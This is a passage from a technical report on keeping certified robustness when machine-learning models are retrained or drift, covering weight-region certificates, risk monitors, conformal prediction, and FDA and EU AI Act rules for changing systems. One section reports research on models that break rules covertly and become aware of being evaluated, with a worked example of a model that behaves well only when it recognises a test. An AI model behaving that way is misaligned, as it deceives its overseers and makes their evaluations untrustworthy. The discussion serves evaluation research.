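where β is the accepted probability that the guarantee is wrong. With β = 5% and 1,000 cases, the correction is 3.9 percentage points, so a box needs a computed error of at most 11.1% to guarantee 15%. With 10,000 cases, the correction is 1.2 points. The sample should not include cases that helped to shape the box, because the optimiser may have fitted the box to their peculiarities. The risks also add up: with five tasks and a β of 5% for each, the probability that at least one guarantee is wrong can be as high as 25%.

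### How much room the region leaves

A safe region can exclude good solutions. In the example with a fixed input, the box with r just under 4/3 lets the first weight vary between 0.67 and 3.33 and the second between −0.33 and 2.33. Suppose a new task requires a negative score for the input (1, 1). That score is the sum of the two weights, which is more than 0.33 everywhere in the box, so no permitted update can learn the task. Yet the weights (−0.6, 0.5) satisfy both requirements, with a score of 0.4 on the old input and −0.1 on the new one.

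One remedy is to use a box of a different shape. If the first weight is at least −1.5 and the second is at least 1, the old score is always at least 0.5. This box contains the original weights and (−1.5, 1), which solves both tasks. But to choose this box, the developer would have to know which weights must change for the new task.

Results from Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues show how much it helps to have data from the next task. They trained a network to recognise two digits, computed a box and then taught it two more. With an ordinary box, accuracy on the second task was 20%. It rose to 73% when they froze 82.5% of the weights, using some data from the second task to choose which ones to leave free. Without such data, the best average was 39%. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 15 points or more for the 73% and 39% averages. The largest boxes were not the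 most useful, apparently because the optimiser enlarged them by widening the ranges of weights that hardly affect the output. The researchers therefore save several boxes during optimisation and stop early.

The other remedy is to compute a new box after each update. The weights (1, 2) are in the original box and give the old input a score of 5, so each weight can now move by up to 5/3. This second box contains (−0.6, 0.5). Small losses can't add up over a series of such boxes, because every box guarantees the same fixed requirement. But the developer needs the old data to compute each new box.

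Without the old data, the developer has to save the old boxes and keep the weights inside all of them. Suppose the weights move to (3, 0) and a new task requires the input (2, −1) to have a positive score. Its score is 6, so the box around the new weights lets each one move by just under 2. The overlap with the first box leaves each weight a range of 2.33, down from 2.67. Further tasks can only shrink the overlap or leave it unchanged.

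On sequences of five handwritten-digit tasks, the method was broadly competitive with established ways of reducing forgetting, which offer no guarantee. Storing old examples helped considerably in the harder settings. For photographs, the researchers trained the whole network on the first task and only its last layer on later tasks. In one setting, the guaranteed accuracy was below the accuracy other methods achieved in practice. This is normal for a worst-case bound, but it means a developer may have to accept a specification well below the system's usual performance.

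They also tested models for detecting hate speech and judging sentiment. Each had a single trainable layer that took the outputs of a commercial or open language model as fixed inputs, and the certificates covered updates to that layer. The method often guaranteed a substantial share of the original accuracy, though results on the new task were sometimes slightly worse. Extending it to a whole language model would be much harder, because intervals widen from layer to layer. In a deep network, this may leave the early layers almost no room to change.

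### Training that tries to preserve the proof

*SHIELD* (Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) trains a system to preserve the classifiers it learned for earlier tasks. The system stores a short list of numbers for each task. A hypernetwork, which is a network that produces the weights of another network, generates a separate classifier from each list. Training uses interval bounds on the inputs to make every classifier resistant to attack, and a penalty discourages the hypernetwork from changing the classifiers it generates for earlier tasks.

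They also give a condition for keeping an old certificate. Let M be the certified margin, meaning the lowest possible score of the correct class minus the highest possible score of any other class when the input varies within its permitted range. According to their theorem, the certificate survives an update if no class score at the original input x changes by more than M/2. The idea is that the correct class loses at most half the margin and a rival gains at most half, so they can't change places. (At exactly half, they could tie.)

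As stated, this condition is too weak, because the certificate covers a range of inputs while the condition checks only x. In the example, suppose the rival class always scores zero. The certified margin is then 2.5, so the condition allows score changes of up to 1.25. Updating the weights from (2, 1) to (8, −2) leaves the score at x = (1, 2) at exactly 4, which satisfies the condition. But the permitted input (0.5, 2.5) now scores 4 − 5 = −1, which is below the rival's zero, so the prediction changes and the certificate no longer holds.

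The argument works if the change is less than M/2 at every permitted input. Proving this requires bounding the difference between two networks over a whole range of inputs, which is another verification problem. It also requires the old inputs, but SHIELD doesn't store any, which is one of its selling points. The penalty makes large changes less likely but doesn't rule them out, so it can't replace such a check.

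Krukowski and colleagues report that SHIELD is up to twice as accurate under attack as earlier methods on several benchmarks. These results don't depend on the theorem, and they are good evidence that the training helps against the attacks tested.

### Staying close to a frozen model

Two papers from 2026 keep the original model as a permanent reference. Both prove something narrower than the claim that an updated model is as good as the old one.

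*Reference-Tail Trust* (Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez, 2026) studies networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as research papers linked by citations. The original network stays frozen, and a learned update proposes changes to its intermediate values as it runs. A separate checker calculates how much harm these changes could do to the output. If the possible harm exceeds a set limit, the system discards the changes and gives the original network's answer.

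For every answer the system gives, they prove that

p_new(c) ≥ e^(−H) · p_old(c) for every class c,

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities from the original and adapted networks and H is the budget. The proof needs no assumption about the quality of the update or about the correct labels. In the main experiment H is 1, so each class keeps at least 37% of its original probability. This doesn't protect the answer itself. Even if the original network gives the correct class a probability of 99%, the adapted one may give it 37% and another class 63%. A second budget limits the average damage over all the nodes in one run, so only a small share of them can change that much.

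The evidence that the update helps is statistical. Across 2,048 test runs, it reduced the average loss by 0.0065. With 95% confidence, the loss rose noticeably (by more than 0.002) in at most 0.95% of runs, and at most 0.51% of nodes went from a right answer to a wrong one. These figures apply to data like the test data, whereas the proved limit applies to any input. A simpler method that corrects only the final output under the same limit reduced the loss by 0.0056 and ran faster, so most of the gain doesn't require changes inside the network.

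The proved limit is relative to the frozen network, so it doesn't weaken over time. If a developer made each adapted network the new reference, a class's probability might fall to e⁻³, or about 5%, of its original value after three replacements.

In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) update language models whose weights have each been rounded to one of 16 levels to save memory. All the values that round to the same level form a cell. The method adds new knowledge by moving weights only within their cells, so rounding the updated weights gives back the released file exactly. They prove that training can't move a weight out of its cell, because the formula for the new weights only produces values inside the cells.

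The results about the model's behaviour were all measured rather than proved. The updated models recalled 83–99% of the new facts, but over one series of six tasks the score on a test of common sense fell by 13.7 points. Liu and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim tests of the released model remain valid for the updated one. In one experiment, they took an update whose training had gone wrong and moved every weight back into its cell. The resulting model had a perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, of about two million, compared with less than 30 for the released model.

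Both this method and a locally invariant domain confine the weights to a box, but only the domain comes with a proof about what the models in the box do. The cells guarantee that the developer can get the old model back, which is useful after a bad update if someone notices the problem. This guarantee had rare exceptions in practice. In two long runs, one weight out of 1.4 billion left its cell at the sixth update.

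Each update also typically used a roughly constant share of the room remaining in the cells, leaving less for later updates. Liu and colleagues estimate that the lifetime capacity is about two to three times what the first task used. Rounding the updated weights to new levels restores the room, but it produces a different file, which becomes the new reference.

### How long a certificate lasts under drift

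Drift can make every model in a certified region worse. If the new distribution differs from the old task's distribution P by at most γ in the probability of any event, every model in the region has error at most δ + γ on the new distribution, where δ is the certified bound on error under P.

Suppose a region guarantees an error of at most 10%, the application tolerates 15%, and the distribution changes by at most 1% a day. The certificate then holds for five days. It may hold much longer, because the bound assumes that all the change makes the model worse, but nobody can prove this without new data or a stronger assumption about the drift. Certificates for a fixed range of inputs don't expire this way, since they don't depend on how often each input occurs.

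Concept shift is worse, because the property itself can become wrong. If the correct answer for the input (1, 2) changes from positive to negative, every model in the certified box gives the wrong answer. Projection then prevents the developer from correcting the mistake, since it moves any model that has learned the new answer back into the box. The developer has to withdraw the old requirement before the model can learn the new answer, and can't tell from the certificate when to do so.

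### The verified model and the one that runs

Most verifiers model a network as computing with exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds its results, so its output can depend on the order of the calculation. For example, the standard 64-bit format can't represent 2⁵³ + 1 exactly. If a computer works out 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right and rounds the sum down to 2⁵³, it gets 0, whereas subtracting first gives 1. Graphics processors often add numbers in an order that varies between runs, so the same weights and input can produce slightly different outputs.

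Szász and colleagues show that an attacker can make the difference large. A calculation like this one can act as a hidden switch that is off in the exact model and on when the network runs on particular hardware. The verifier then proves a property of the harmless model, while the deployed one behaves differently. They built such networks, which misled every verifier they tested.

Without an attacker, rounding usually matters only when a result is close to the limit. The organisers of VNN-COMP face this problem when they check reported violations. If the input meets the specification exactly but the network's output breaks it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool gets its points, but its result doesn't count as refuting another tool's proof. A developer can allow for ordinary rounding by requiring a margin, such as a score of at least 0.01 instead of 0. Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez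 calculate limits on the rounding errors and subtract them from the permitted damage.

A margin is safe only if it covers every order of calculation the deployed system might use. Szász and colleagues argue that this makes proofs about deployed networks much harder to compute. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known limit on its rounding error, as a possible solution. For other systems, the certificate has to describe the hardware and software as well as the network. A system with a new graphics card or numerical library can then count as a new version that needs checking, even if every weight stays the same.

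## Can a loss of robustness be detected while the system runs?

A guarantee that holds only while drift is slow is of little use unless someone measures the drift. People can check a sample of the model's recent answers and raise an alarm when the error rate is clearly higher than before release. But monitoring repeats this comparison many times, perhaps for years, and an ordinary statistical test is valid for only one.

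### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

When nothing has changed, an ordinary test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If a developer runs such a test on new data each day, the probability of at least one false alarm is 40% after ten days and 99% after 90. This probability also grows when each test reuses all the data so far, but more slowly, because the tests overlap.

In a simulation in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) generated up to 1,000 random results with a known average and computed an ordinary lower bound, which should exceed the true average at most 10% of the time. The bound met that limit when they computed it once, at a fixed sample size. When they recomputed it as the data came in, the share of runs in which it had ever been too high quickly passed 10%.

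A developer could divide the permitted probability of error among the tests, giving half to the first, a quarter to the second and so on. If the total is 5%, the tenth test gets only 0.005%, so it requires very strong evidence. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that even a more generous division gave much weaker bounds than necessary, because it does not account for successive tests using mostly the same data.

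Their alternative is a confidence sequence. This is a series of lower bounds Lₜ on the risk R that satisfies

P(R ≥ Lₜ for every t) ≥ 1 − δ.

A confidence sequence remains valid whenever and however often the developer checks it, whereas an ordinary bound is guaranteed to hold only at one time t chosen in advance.

One can construct such a sequence by betting. Suppose a model's error rate used to be 10%, and someone bets against the claim that it is still no higher. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money. Each wrong answer multiplies it by 2.8 and each right answer by 0.8. At an error rate of 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain. The probability of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 1/20, because a bettor who stops there has on average at least 20 times that probability, and the average can't exceed 1. If the error rate has risen to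 30%, the money typically reaches 20 units after about 20 cases. To get a bound instead of an alarm, one runs a separate bet against each possible error rate and discards the rates for which the bettor has reached 20 units.

### A monitor for a fixed model

The monitor that Podkopaev and Ramdas propose compares two bounds. Before release, labelled held-out cases give an upper bound U on the model's original risk. In use, a confidence sequence gives a lower bound Lₜ on its average risk so far. The monitor raises an alarm when

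Lₜ > U + ε,

where ε is the tolerance. If each bound is wrong with a probability of at most 2.5%, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This requires a loss with known limits, independent cases and correct labels, which may arrive late. It requires nothing about the kind of shift, and the distribution may keep moving.

The monitor is designed to ignore harmless shifts. In one experiment, a network trained on clean handwritten digits was tested on distorted ones. Only moving the digit within the image consistently triggered the alarm, though a person would arguably find this the mildest of the distortions tried.

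Because the monitor tracks the average risk so far, it enforces the average rule and shares its weakness. If the error rate is 10% for 300 days and then jumps to 20%, with a tolerance of five points, even a monitor given the exact error rate would not raise an alarm for another 300 days, when the average reaches 15%. The remedy is to start a new test every day and act on the first alarm from any of them. This changes the guarantee. A false alarm will probably come eventually, but by a result of the statistician Gary Lorden, the average wait for one is at least 1/δ steps, or 1,000 days if each test has a δ of 0.1%.

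### Monitoring a model that adapts

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, extend the test to a model that changes with every batch of data. They compare

[R(θ₁, P₁) + … + R(θₜ, Pₜ)] / t with R(θ₀, P₀) + ε,

so each version counts for the period in which it was in use, and the original model on the original data remains the reference. If correct labels were available, the earlier monitor would need hardly any modification. But test-time adaptation is meant for situations without them.

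Schirmer and colleagues therefore use the model's own uncertainty, which is 1 minus the probability it gives to its preferred answer, and flag a case when this uncertainty is above a threshold. Suppose that before release, the monitor flagged 5% of all cases even though the model answered them correctly. In use, it flags 30% of all cases. If correctly answered cases that are flagged still make up at most 5% of all cases, the model must be wrong in at least 25%.

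The bound is valid under a slightly weaker condition. The error rate equals the flagged share, minus the cases that are flagged but right, plus those that are wrong but not flagged. So 30% − 5% is a true lower bound as long as, on average over time,

flagged but right now ≤ flagged but right before + wrong but not flagged now.

This assumption protects against false alarms but not against missed failures. If a new camera lowers the model's confidence on images that it still classifies correctly, the left side grows and the monitor may raise a false alarm. If the model starts making mistakes with full confidence, the right side grows. The assumption then holds easily, but the flagged share doesn't rise, so the monitor raises no alarm.

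The threshold also has to change with the model. Tent makes even wrong predictions more confident, so a fixed threshold would flag fewer and fewer cases. After each update, Schirmer and colleagues run the new version on the same 1,000 labelled cases from before release and choose the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones. Using only 100 cases worked nearly as well.

They tested the monitor with several adaptation methods and a tolerance of five points. On photographs with heavy artificial noise, it raised an alarm within 25 steps for every method. It also detected the decline on school yearbook photos. It raised no alarm on unaltered photographs or on satellite images, where the error rose but remained within the tolerance. When they made Tent collapse by setting its learning rate too high, the monitor raised an alarm soon afterwards. A simpler monitor that treated the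 uncertainty as the error rate failed to detect the yearbook decline under every method.

These are good results, but they allow a total false-alarm probability of up to 20%, and checking the assumption requires labels, which the method is meant to do without. The assumption held in most of the tests. But for methods that adapt only a network's last layer, uncertainty gave such a loose bound that the alarm failed under severe shift, which a developer without labels might not have noticed. The researchers had to use a different measure for those methods.

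### Using a few labels well

A compromise is to label a few cases and let another model guess the labels of the rest. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the risk as

average loss with guessed labels + average of (true loss − loss with guessed labels),

where the first average covers the unlabelled cases and the second the labelled ones. If the guessed labels suggest an error rate of 12%, and on the labelled cases the true rate is five points above the guessed one, the estimate is 17%. It is correct on average however bad the guesses are, so the false-alarm guarantee needs no assumption about their quality. Better guesses make the estimate less noisy and the alarm faster.

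In their main image experiment, each step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled images, and noise increased until the risk passed the limit at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at around step 760, and a monitor using only the labelled images raised one at around step 800. The label-free monitor of Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm during the test. The comparison with Schirmer and colleagues' monitor is slightly unfair, because the monitored model was fixed and they had said that their way of setting thresholds needed further work for fixed models.

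For a small language model answering exam questions, the risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. When GPT-4.1 supplied the guesses, the alarm came at about step 450 on average, so the extra data shortened the delay, but most of it, about 170 steps, remained.

### Adjusting instead of raising an alarm

Some systems can respond to drift by reporting more uncertainty. Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a set of answers meant to contain the correct one with a chosen frequency, say 90%. If a model's house-price estimates were within £20,000 of the actual price in 90% of past sales, the set for the next house is the estimate plus or minus £20,000. This works if the past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but drift violates that condition.

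Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct for drift by adjusting the width. Let α be the target miss rate, here 10%, and αₜ the level used to construct the set at time t. A lower level gives a wider set. With errₜ equal to 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001, so nine hits balance one miss.

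The gap between the actual miss rate over T steps and the target is at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

The proof shows that the level stays between −γ and 1 + γ. When the level drops below zero, the set contains every possible answer, so the next step can't be a miss and the level rises. When it exceeds one, the set is empty, so the next step must be a miss and the level falls. The level's total change is γ times the difference between expected and actual misses, so that difference is also bounded. With γ = 0.01 and a starting level of 0.1, the difference per step is at most 91/T after T steps, or about 0.09 after 1,000 steps and 0.009 after 10,000.

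This guarantee covers every possible sequence of data, including one chosen by an attacker. It holds even if the model is retrained at any time or influences its own future inputs. Few guarantees for fixed models carry over so completely to systems that change over time. However, the method needs the correct answer after every prediction. If answers arrive late, it adjusts to old conditions. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) derives an error bound for individual moments that depends on how far the data shift during the delay.

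Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. They measured coverage, the fraction of sets that contained the true value, over two-year windows. Coverage stayed within the range that chance alone would produce. With a fixed level, it fell far below the target for some stocks, including that of the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 crisis. However, a month of poor coverage could go unnoticed in a two-year average.

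### How correct average coverage hides bad periods

A useless method can hit its average coverage target exactly. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a baseline that ignores the data. For a target of 90%, it outputs the set of all possible answers nine times and then an empty set once, so its coverage is exactly 90% after every ten predictions.

Adaptive conformal inference can also have a long run of failures. Suppose conditions become so easy that 400 predictions in a row are hits. With γ = 0.01, the level rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the sets become narrow. If conditions then change abruptly, the method can miss 56 times in a row before the level falls below zero. The miss rate over all 456 steps is 12%, close to the target, even though every set after the change was wrong. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026)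 makes the general point that long-run coverage doesn't ensure reliable coverage at any individual time.

Requiring the long-run error rate to stay closer to its target can make individual prediction sets worse. After a million cases, an ideal predictor that misses each case with a probability of exactly 10% will typically be about 300 misses above or below the expected number by chance. Adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.01 guarantees a difference of at most 91. To meet this guarantee, it has to make some sets too wide and others too narrow, even if nothing drifts. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that no method can avoid this. If the permitted difference grows at least as fast as √T, where T is the number of cases, a method can stay within it and still do as well on stable data, in order of magnitude, as ordinary conformal prediction. Any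 tighter limit worsens performance on stable data. They give a method that keeps this loss as small as possible by departing from ordinary conformal prediction only when the limit requires it.

Some guarantees cover shorter periods. An earlier one by Gibbs and Candès assumed a known amount of shift, data from a particular kind of random process and a model that is never refitted, as *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) points out. The 2022 method bounds local coverage without these assumptions.

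### Separating harmless from harmful shifts

Conformal methods can also raise alarms. For each new case, one computes the share of past cases on which the model was at least as far off. If nothing has changed, every value of this share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A conformal test martingale bets on the next value, and gains from betting are evidence of a change. It reacts to harmless changes too. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, slow harmless and slow harmful drift produced similar results, and the method consistently detected only sharp drift. The evidence can also shrink over time as the changed data join the past cases used for comparison.

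In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) try to fix this by weighting past cases. Their example is a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. If a hospital starts treating more young adults, WATCH gives more weight to past young adults, so it raises no alarm if the model works as well for them as before. If the new patients are much older than any in the earlier data, there are no suitable past cases to weight, and the alarm goes off.

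A second martingale tracks only the inputs and helps to identify the cause of an alarm. If a new microbe is especially severe in children, the main alarm goes off without any change in the patients' ages, which points to concept shift. This diagnosis can be wrong, because the same microbe may also bring more children to the hospital, which sets off both monitors. The weights are estimates, so an alarm may also mean that they are wrong. Earlier versions of the paper omitted an assumption that the theory needs, though Prinster and colleagues say that this doesn't affect their practical and experimental claims.

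### What detection costs

All monitors that are reliable without strong assumptions need labels. For a single test with a known baseline and n labelled cases, a simple one-sided 95% bound on the error rate has a margin of √(ln 20 / 2n), the same as the sampling correction for certified regions of weights. This gives the following sample sizes.

| Rise in error | Labelled cases | Days at 20 labels a day |
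|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 150 | 8 |
| 5 points | 600 | 30 |
| 2.5 points | 2,400 | 120 |
| 1 point | 15,000 | 750 |

Even with 600 cases, the test misses a true rise of exactly five points about half the time. A bound of the same type that is valid at every moment needs roughly 1,400 cases, or 70 days of data, for a margin of five points. If the model makes 1,000 decisions a day, a five-point rise causes 50 extra errors a day, or 3,500 over those 70 days.

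Better bounds need fewer labels when errors are rare. If the error rate rises from 10% to 15%, a bettor with the best possible stakes typically reaches 20 units after about 245 cases. But a developer rarely knows either rate exactly. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, 1,000 held-out cases left the baseline uncertain by about 2.5 percentage points. With a tolerance of five points, a ten-point rise then exceeds the alarm limit by only 2.5 points, and confirming that with the simple bound takes 2,400 labels.

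The labels also have to include enough positive cases. Checking whether a mammography model's sensitivity has fallen by five percentage points requires data from about 600 women with cancer. At the 1.7% cancer rate in the British test data, finding that many means screening around 35,000 women and waiting up to three years for some of the diagnoses. Screening found 73 cancers during the London deployment, which gives a margin of 14 points.

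### What a monitor can miss

More unlabelled data can't replace these labels if the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same. In the mammography study, the model's sensitivity on the same images was much lower under the wider definition of "cancer". A label-free monitor would have received the same data under both definitions, so it would have raised an alarm under both or neither.

A change in the model can also stop a test from measuring what it used to. Tent's uncertainty threshold is a mild example, since a developer can reset it. The problem is harder to fix when a model can recognise the test. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported on training models not to break rules covertly. In tests of OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But during training, references to being evaluated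 also became more common in the models' written reasoning, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of the tests, the measured rate is 8%. If a later version recognises 80% of them, the measured rate falls to 2%, although it breaks the rule just as often in use. A confidence sequence computed from these tests would be mathematically correct but would show an improvement.

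Checking a random sample of real cases avoids staged tests, but serious violations may be too rare to appear in a small sample. To show with 95% confidence that a model breaks a rule in fewer than one in 10,000 cases, people have to check about 30,000 cases and find no violation. At 20 cases a day, this takes about four years, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model several times.

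## What do regulators and certifiers accept for systems that change?

A regulator who tests a model before it goes on sale has evidence about only that version. Ethicists call this the update problem. *Data over dialogue* (2025) explains that the rules for medical products were developed for products such as drugs, which do not change after approval. For a model that can learn, the regulator must either authorise only the submitted version or decide in advance which changes to allow.

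### The FDA's plans for change

A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) together with its device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. The plan developed from a protocol that the FDA proposed in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The FDA finalised its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it the following August as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

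In the December 2024 text, the FDA asks for three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often updates will happen and whether software will make them automatically.
- The modification protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release and monitoring of each update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together.

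The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These can include retraining on more data of the same kind, supporting another scanner, or adding the patient's age as an input. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) also lists slight adaptations of the intended use as acceptable, but the FDA's text requires the device to stay within its intended use. A manufacturer can still plan to tune the device for a subgroup of the patients it already covers.

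The plan can include automatic updates, and the FDA suggests setting explicit limits on them. The device company StarFish Medical reads the 2025 version the same way. If an update misses a pass mark for reasons connected with the plan, the manufacturer must record the failure and keep the update out of service. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application, and the FDA can go to court if the manufacturer departs from the plan.

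The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original and the version just before it. This combines what Feng and colleagues called Baseline and Reset, but it still doesn't prevent later gains from being lost. Suppose the plan allows a loss of five points in either comparison, and successive versions have accuracies of 80, 90, 86, 82 and 78 percent. Every version passes, although the last is 12 points worse than the second. Feng and colleagues' rule compares a candidate with every version approved so far, so it would have rejected the version with 82 percent accuracy.

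The reference version also matters to other manufacturers, because many devices reach the US market by comparison with an existing product. The new device must match the existing product as it was before any changes under that product's plan. Once the FDA has cleared the changed product in a later application, that version can serve as a reference too. In that application, the FDA doesn't intend to re-examine the individual planned changes, but it asks for the device's current performance.

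### A plan in use

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from CT scans. The FDA authorised it with a change plan. The second version adds a vision transformer that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and it falls back on the first version when the lung capacity measurement is missing. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The paper's authors include staff of the software's maker.

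Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. The two versions disagreed about ten patients, which works out to eight corrected diagnoses and two new errors. The plan had set a margin of ten percentage points for the comparison. The 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity was −1.2 to +9.1 points, so the new version passed easily.

The margin is generous for a test with an original sensitivity of 41%. A version with a sensitivity of 31.5% could pass if the study were large enough, and it would detect almost a quarter fewer patients than the original. The absolute requirement was only a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%.

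Testing both versions on the same patients isolates the effect of the update. But the scans came from registries and trials that collected cases between 2005 and 2018, so the result is weak evidence of how either version performs on current patients. If a developer tests many successive versions on one such set and keeps those that score well, the scores will also overstate performance.

Most manufacturers have not asked for a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 168 such devices in 2024, of which 28 (16.7%) had a plan. Fifteen of those 28 were for radiology. The count covers authorised plans and doesn't measure how many manufacturers have since updated a device under one.

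### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include most medical AI that needs an outside assessor. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must ensure that these systems achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from their environment.

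This is incomplete as a robustness criterion. It includes time, which most technical definitions leave out, but it states neither a tolerance nor a set of changes. "Consistently" could mean the anchored rule or the step rule. Providers have to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and that figure is a natural anchor, but it isn't a fixed one if a provider can lower it with every release.

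Article 15 also covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Developers of systems that continue to learn in use must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and must mitigate any loop that remains. This goes further than a rule about accuracy, because a feedback loop can distort the data that a provider uses to measure accuracy.

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that alters the system's intended purpose, or one that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems. For systems that keep learning, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider fixed in advance and described in the technical documentation.

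The description of future changes under the EU AI Act resembles an FDA plan, but with fewer instructions for writing it. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description has to be. A provider might write "monthly retraining on new hospital data" or give exact limits for the data, the method and the results. An assessor could work out what the approval permits only if the provider gave the exact limits.

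Article 72 also requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime after release, and to check that it still complies. The article prescribes no statistical test, so a provider would have to justify its choice of method and alarm limit. The Commission also has to publish guidance on post-market monitoring, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

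None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet, because an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review reports that they will apply to systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. They will apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

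### Standards for robustness

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to the law firm CMS. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has recognised for the purpose, can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Without a harmonised standard for robustness, each provider has to choose a measure and persuade the assessor that it is suitable. Article 15 itself only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

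In the meantime, the appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* directs developers of neural networks to the ISO/IEC 24029 series for assessment methods. These are international documents, and following them doesn't by itself create a presumption of compliance with EU law. They define robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance "under any circumstances", the definition that Tamponi and colleagues reported.

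Taken literally, those circumstances could include retraining. But the definition doesn't help to assess retraining, because it has no reference version. A model that starts at 80% accuracy, improves to 90% and then falls to 85% has kept its level of performance compared with the first version, but not compared with the second. The second part of the series, from 2023, concerns formal proofs about neural networks. Such a proof must be repeated after an update unless it covers a whole region of weights.

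### A model retrained every month

Suppose a manufacturer sells software that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays of adults, and retrains it every month on recent images. Its original sensitivity was 90%. The plan permits retraining on new adult X-rays if sensitivity stays within two percentage points of both the original and the latest version. The table shows how four invented events would be treated under the US rules and under the AI Act as it will apply from August 2028.

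| Event | FDA, with an authorised plan | AI Act, with the same plan documented |
|---|---|---|
| March: the new version passes every test | Release without a new application | No substantial modification |
| July: sensitivity is four points lower | Record the failure and do not release | Outside the planned range, so release would probably need a new assessment |
| October: doctors adopt a new definition of pneumonia | New application | Probably a new assessment, since nobody planned for the change |
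| December: the manufacturer adds children | New application | New assessment, because the intended purpose changes |

In one of the US FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different reference standard to decide which answers are correct. That update falls outside the plan. So a plan can cover many changes in the inputs, but concept shift will probably require the manufacturer to go back to the regulator.

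If July's cases were unusually difficult, the original version might have scored only 82% on them, and blocking the new version, which scored 86%, would keep a worse model in service. A careful plan would therefore compare the new version with both the recorded 90% and the original version's score on July's images. It would also specify what happens when the two comparisons disagree, such as releasing the update with a warning to hospitals.

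Monthly testing also takes a lot of data. If two equally good versions disagree on 4% of pneumonia cases, a test at the 5% level needs about 620 confirmed cases to have an 80% chance of showing that the new version is within two points of the old one. If the candidate were exactly two points worse every month, there is a 46% chance that at least one of twelve independent tests would pass it.

The feedback rule could apply to this model too. Doctors may order a CT scan for the patients it flags, and the scans will reveal some pneumonias that X-rays don't show. Unflagged patients with the same disease are labelled "healthy" in the training data, so the next version learns its predecessor's mistakes. The manufacturer can reduce this by having doctors examine a random sample of unflagged patients more closely. However, a recital of the Act describes continued learning as automatic adaptation.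 A model that staff retrain by hand may therefore fall outside the feedback rule, even though it has the same feedback loop. Its planned updates would still not count as substantial modifications under the general definition.

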